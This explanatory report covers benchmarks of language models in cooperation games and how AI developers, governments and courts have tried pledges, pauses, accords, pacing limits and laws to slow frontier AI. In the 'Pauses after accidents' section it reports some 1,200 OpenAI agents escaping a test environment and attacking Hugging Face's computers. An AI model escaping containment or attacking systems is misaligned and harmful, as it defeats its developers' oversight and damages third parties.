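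### Mechanisms that language models can use

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tests whether changing the rules makes language models cooperate. Six models, all from 2024 or 2025, played four games in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it also takes $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut.

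The researchers compared ordinary play with four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. Under mediation, players could delegate their decision to a program, which followed a published plan that took account of who else had delegated. A contract set side payments between the players.

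The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is what they earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
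| Reputation, with partners' own records | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, grim trigger sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%, well below the 80% in the experiment. The shortfalls in cooperation therefore come from how the models played.

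Reputation failed partly because many models soon had poor records. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time. A good record also brought little reward, because the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Showing the models more of the past seemed to make the results worse, although the difference between the two reputation scores is within the margin of error. The results for repetition are more relevant to agents acting for the leading AI developers, which deal with the same few rivals repeatedly.

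Contracts did well because one good proposal was enough. Each model proposed a contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect if they all accepted it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' proposals achieved this only 50% to 67% of the time. Mediators scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often refused to let the mediator decide for them, even when doing so would have benefited them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised which action was best and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

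Contracts also divided the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. A user whose agent agrees too readily could lose much of the benefit of a deal, although the gap narrowed considerably in the simulation where users could switch.

Software carried out every contract and every mediator's decision without error. The experiment therefore tests whether language models can find and accept good terms, but not what happens when a party can hide its actions or refuse to pay. The results are encouraging for agents on a platform that can enforce the terms.

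### Whether reasoning causes free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, become free riders in public goods games. This finding would be worrying if it meant that better reasoning makes AI agents less cooperative.

Newer results also show free-riding but cast doubt on reasoning as the explanation. Tewolde and colleagues found that, in games without a mechanism to support cooperation, recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. In the most direct comparison, Gemini 3 Flash defected both with its reasoning switched on and with it off. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in most of the games, though it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all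 their models on records of earlier reasoning, and that this leads models to defect even without a reasoning step.

Defecting was also the correct response to the models' instructions, which were to maximise their own points in games where defection usually does that. The same models cooperated far more when a mechanism made cooperation score higher, and the reasons they gave most often were their own payoff and the game's equilibrium. An agent that reasons well about its own interest may therefore be easier to govern with good rules than one that cooperates out of habit and might stop when the wording changes.

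### Stories, numbers and textbook games

*GT-HarmBench* presents similar dilemmas as stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Across 1,535 such stories, 15 models chose the action that was best for both sides taken together 61% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models averaged 47%, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models were not consistently less cooperative.

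Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of these prisoner's dilemmas and GPT-5.2 in 59%, although both nearly always defected in CoopEval's one-off games. The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of games. When *GT-HarmBench* removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. Even adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points.

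A model given a bare payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma may recall the well-known textbook answer. Textbooks also explain that tit for tat works well when the game repeats, so good play in repeated games could partly be recall too. In CoopEval, the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. A real negotiation between AI agents would not come with a payoff table, so results from less familiar games are a better guide to how agents would negotiate.

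The stories also have weaknesses. GPT-5.1 both wrote them and judged which were good enough to keep. A model gives up nothing by choosing restraint in a story, and the description of the dangers may itself prompt a cautious answer.

The effect of a mechanism depends just as much on how researchers present it. In *GT-HarmBench*, where a mechanism is only an extra passage in the prompt, a trusted mediator raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, but contracts raised it by only 3. Contracts did much better in CoopEval because they changed the payoffs. In *GT-HarmBench*, a contract told each model what the other had agreed to do, but the model could still choose freely. In games of chicken, models that learned that the other side would give way often pressed ahead. Contracts raised the share of these games in which neither side gave way from 6% to 38%, and exchanging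 messages before the choice raised it to 26%. The mediator's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because a model that follows a private recommendation could just be obeying an instruction.

### Agents and the companies behind them

For AI agents that will bargain with each other, the instructions may matter more than the model. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing how much risk the company's executive liked to take. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

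A company therefore can't assume that a rival's agent will cooperate just because the underlying model cooperated in a test. The rival could change one sentence in the prompt without anyone outside noticing. As with the programs that read each other, commitments work only if the other side can see what determines the agent's behaviour. The company would need to verify the instructions as well as the model, or sign a contract that makes the agent's owner liable for what the agent does.

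These experiments are much weaker evidence about AI companies. In the race with human players, choosing unsafe instead of safe in one round added less than 3 pence to a participant's immediate earnings, and the total bonus could not exceed £5. The language models had no money at stake. Larger stakes might make a company's directors think harder about the risk, but they would also make winning more tempting, so it is unclear in which direction the small stakes distort the results.

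The setback in the race also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident in AI development could harm rivals and the public. Participants acted unsafely more than half of the time when only their own winnings were at risk. They might be more careful if others could suffer, or less careful because they would bear only part of the loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* does not test shared harm, and proposes that later experiments add monitoring, liability, commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

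## What AI developers and governments have tried

AI developers' own actions are better evidence than games played for small sums of money. Since 2023, developers have made pledges, paused training after accidents and called for common limits, and governments have passed a few laws. Whether any of these measures can change a developer's choice depends on what the developer would lose by breaking the rule, who would notice, and which rivals the rule does not cover.

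### Pledges without penalties

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to define levels of risk they would not accept, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those levels, and to publish their policies by February 2025.

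Several companies missed that deadline without any penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, based on what each had made public. The average score was just over half of the possible points. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A company may have scored low because it kept its precautions secret rather than because it neglected them, but outsiders could not tell which.

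Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The payoff table predicts this change, since a developer that paces alone gets 1 while its rival gets 8. But the new policy allows Anthropic to continue development when the leading developers are close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most dangerous race.

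A promise can also depend on what every rival does. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if all its rivals did too, and objects that one of them never will. Such a pledge protects the company that makes it but lets any rival veto the slowdown. It also leaves open who decides whether the rivals have slowed down.

### Pauses after accidents

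In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the incident as the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed its wider development. In September, after further incidents, it again stopped training its most capable models.

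Anthropic has held models back too. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had delayed its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept delays for safety, but they are not evidence of cooperation. An accident lowers a developer's expected gain from continuing, so pausing can be its best choice even if its rivals keep going. The developer asks nothing of them in return and decides for itself when to resume. In September, while OpenAI was dealing with its incidents, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

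### The call to slow down together

In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development (Scripps News, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, 2026).

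Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. It proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Developers and governments in democratic countries coordinate the pace of AI development.
- The United States seeks an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

The second step could be a set of checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

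Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Their replies showed publicly that the leaders of rival companies shared the concern, which can help in a stag hunt. But none of them accepted a specific limit on speed, so a company that kept racing would not have broken any promise.

Only the first step took effect at once. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would open its safety practices to outside evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. One of these evaluators, the non-profit METR, has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

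People disagree about how much the evaluators can see. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that developers have withheld full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. This is the same transparency dilemma that arises in arms control, but within a single country.

Detecting a problem does not create a penalty, and without a penalty, even guaranteed detection would not deter racing. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

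### A standards authority and a White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a body that would set common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

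The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business, and a federal agency oversees FINRA's work. The AI companies have no such law or oversight. A purely private AI authority could expel a member, but that member could keep selling AI. The reports on the plan described no enforcement powers. The chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme lacked such powers, unlike the nuclear industry's INPO.

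On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

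On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing controls on their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

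These dates make the accord easier to check than the pledges of 2023. In January, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to learn whether the auditor found anything, because each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method.

The accord also does not limit how fast developers advance. A developer can meet all four conditions while moving as fast as it can, so the temptation gain of 2 would not change. Better controls may still make an accident less likely at any given speed. A company that ignored the accord would lose some public trust, and perhaps the goodwill of an administration that buys AI services. Developers outside the accord, including all those in China, would face neither loss. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by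 Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Proposals for a common limit

In November the companies' leaders began to discuss what form a limit on development might take. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Altman endorsed the idea. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date.

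Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a score that no developer's model may go below.

An advantage of perplexity is that an evaluator can calculate it, but Pachocki concedes that developers do so in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. A developer could also advance without exceeding the limit, because some kinds of training make a model much better at mathematics or programming but not at predicting ordinary text. That may be why Pachocki wants other measurements too. The developers would need to agree on a standard text and method, and an outsider would have to run the test on their unreleased models.

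Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the law could pace the frontier by limiting the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities, or by forbidding them to train and deploy models above a certain capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, with a government agency setting the thresholds. The agency could also block the release of a dangerous model.

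Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to build its successors, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

A rough calculation shows how much such a wait might slow research. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, and each new model makes research 50% faster than the old one. Without a wait, the developer gets as much done in the next 120 days as it would in 180 days with the old model. A 14-day wait reduces this to 173 days' worth, a loss of about 4%. The loss is 17% with a 60-day wait and 25% with a 90-day wait. It is larger if new models speed up research by more than 50%, so a wait slows research most when AI is accelerating its own development fastest.

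Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers would raise in stages. To move up a stage, a company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of that stage, starting with the risk that humans can't see and understand what the model is doing. They also want the whole industry to accept common rules.

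The two companies therefore broadly agree on a rule that developers should not advance capabilities until safety has caught up, but they differ over who would enforce it. Amodei wants Congress to create an enforcer, while UA.News reports that OpenAI's statement explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a specified consequence, OpenAI's version is a promise that companies have an incentive to break.

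Legislation may be slow. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, which could help a bill through Congress, but Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI and could veto the bill.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his second essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted more time to improve its security and its methods for keeping models in line with human intentions. No accident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

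Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers, if they did not slow down too.

The delay is harder to explain with the payoff table than the pauses after accidents are, because a developer that paces alone does worse than one that races. One explanation is that a six-week delay is a small, partial slowdown with private benefits, such as making it harder for a rival to steal the model. Amodei offers another, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned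 down why they did so. Those companies, he says, then take more interest in the practice.

If a developer that races loses more than 2 in staff and customers to one that paces, the temptation gain disappears and pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. This would work without a treaty or a court, but only if recruits and customers can see which company is pacing and care enough to give up pay or performance. The evidence so far is Amodei's own account, and it concerns practices that cost much less than a long slowdown. thezvi suspects that some applicants name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that by staying in front, Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be safer.

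Tech Trenches doubts that anyone could check the delay, because outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the plan behind it, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did move the date. That risk also makes the prospectus better evidence for the delay than the essay is.

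Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. A major index added the company that same day, which forced many funds to buy, so the rise may not mean that investors saw no cost in slowing down.

### When slowing down together breaks the law

American antitrust law treats a company that restrains itself very differently from competitors that agree to restrain themselves together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without looking at their effects. These include price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to restrict output.

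Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction of output, because the developers would be agreeing to produce less, or to produce it later, than they would under competition. If a court agreed, the safety motive would probably not make the agreement lawful. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down.

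Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, says developers could cooperate by testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power, setting standards, or pausing together when a model fails a safety test. He argues that a joint pause is potentially the most useful of these but also among the hardest to defend in court. Even the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival might become an illegal agreement once the rival accepted the help.

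The law therefore hinders the agreements that would do the most to remove the temptation gain. It interferes less with the threat of renewed racing, because a developer may watch its rivals and match their pace without any agreement. But developers could hardly settle what counts as cheating without talking to each other.

In September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money as a result. Much of their case rests on the public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September, though they also cite the employees' statement of July. Public declarations that help rivals coordinate may therefore also be evidence against them. The plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement, since courts do not normally infer one just because competitors behave alike.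 The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

The risk of antitrust lawsuits can keep developers out of an agreement, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose a pacing agreement raises each developer's payoff from 3 to 6 but carries a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit over harm of 4 to its customers. With triple damages, each developer's expected damages are 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, which exceeds the gain of 3, so neither signs. With ordinary damages they would be 1.2, and both would sign. An existing law on joint research limits plaintiffs to ordinary damages and guarantees a hearing under the rule of reason, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict output.

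Felstead suggests that Congress amend this law to allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger, subject to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Without new legislation, the antitrust agencies could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in 2024. Developers can also ask the Department of Justice for its opinion on a particular plan before acting.

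Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. They were partly talking about different measures. A company can host embedded evaluators or pause its own work without coordinating with competitors, and shared tests may survive antitrust law's rule of reason. A waiver would matter most for a binding limit on speed.

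Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Their suspicion has some basis, since sharing information helped sellers of Danish concrete and American sugar charge more. A waiver could reduce this danger by covering only safety, requiring officials to be present at the talks, and having an expiry date.

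If a statute or regulator sets the limit, developers do not need to agree with each other, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. The limit can also cover companies that would never have signed an agreement.

### Laws and the revenue at stake

The laws in force mostly require developers to assess risks, publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

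The table compares the largest fines with the revenue of a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

| Law | Largest fine | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |
| California | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | About half an hour |

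The European fine is large enough to affect a developer's decisions. Suppose that skipping a required assessment lets a developer release a model six weeks early, and that the model raises its revenue by a quarter during those weeks. The extra revenue would about equal the maximum fine. But if the developer thinks there is only an even chance that the Commission will catch it and impose that fine, the expected fine is about half the gain. Some of the customers it wins may also stay for years. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market is a stronger deterrent.

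Fines under American state laws are too small on their own to deter a leading developer. A violation would bring bad publicity and could help an injured person sue. Companies may comply for those reasons, or because compliance costs little, especially if they write their own standards. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own policy, and fears that developers will prepare one document for the regulator and act on another.

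None of these laws limits how fast a developer may advance, so a larger fine would not turn them into pacing agreements. A company that assesses its risks, publishes its policy and reports its accidents may advance as fast as it likes. The laws could still support a later limit by giving officials the information and expertise they would need to enforce it.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. This would keep state laws in place while Congress debates, but the rules would differ from state to state.

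### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, China could use the channel to explain what had happened before the United States mistook it for a deliberate attack. Under a future agreement, the channel could also help the two governments tell false alarms from cheating.

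So far, neither government has agreed to limit development, so a country that races breaks no promise and inspectors have nothing to verify. The dialogue is also bilateral, and it excludes the twenty-one other countries and the European Union that called for international oversight of frontier AI in the same month.

Amodei wants talks with China to continue while the United States keeps its restrictions on chip exports. The restrictions don't require China's consent, and by lengthening the American lead they would let American developers slow down more before China catches up. On Amodei's figures, four delays of six weeks would use up most of a six-month lead if China kept its pace. But China has little reason to limit its own development if the restrictions stay in place whatever it does. Offering to ease them in return for verified restraint would work as a side payment, though easing them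 would also leave China with more computing power if the agreement failed.

### Whether incumbents are protecting themselves

Many critics believe that the leading companies want regulation because it would hold back their competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the embedded evaluators as a case of raising rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the government imposes it on everyone. It also criticizes Amodei for predicting enormous damage from AI agents within six to twelve months without explaining how he reached that figure.

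The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that new companies could not afford the rules. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which is 0.4% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion but more than many start-ups earn. The article also questions METR's independence, saying that part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up doesn't settle whether METR is independent, because the finding also supports Anthropic's argument that AI is moving too fast.

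Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replies that Anthropic's leaders are sincere and that the dispute is a real disagreement about the technology. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually bend regulation to their interests slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. Companies can still lobby privately, however. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it after criticism, including over whether it would override state laws. Trump, by contrast, has asked why companies would want rules that he believes would bankrupt them.

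The audits and evaluators in Amodei's plan would cost a large company roughly the same as a small one that trains a similar model, so they would favour the large one unless the law exempts small developers or pays for the evaluators. The plan's limit on capability would instead hold back the companies in front. The charge of self-protection is therefore stronger against a law that contains only audits and evaluators than against one that also includes the limit. A law without the limit would be easier for Congress to pass, and it would leave the leaders with weaker competitors and no obligation to slow down.

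Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and credits Amodei for admitting it. But he notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which raised about $81 billion in November. The sale gave Anthropic new owners who benefit from its growth, so any later slowdown will be harder to justify unless its rivals have to slow down too.
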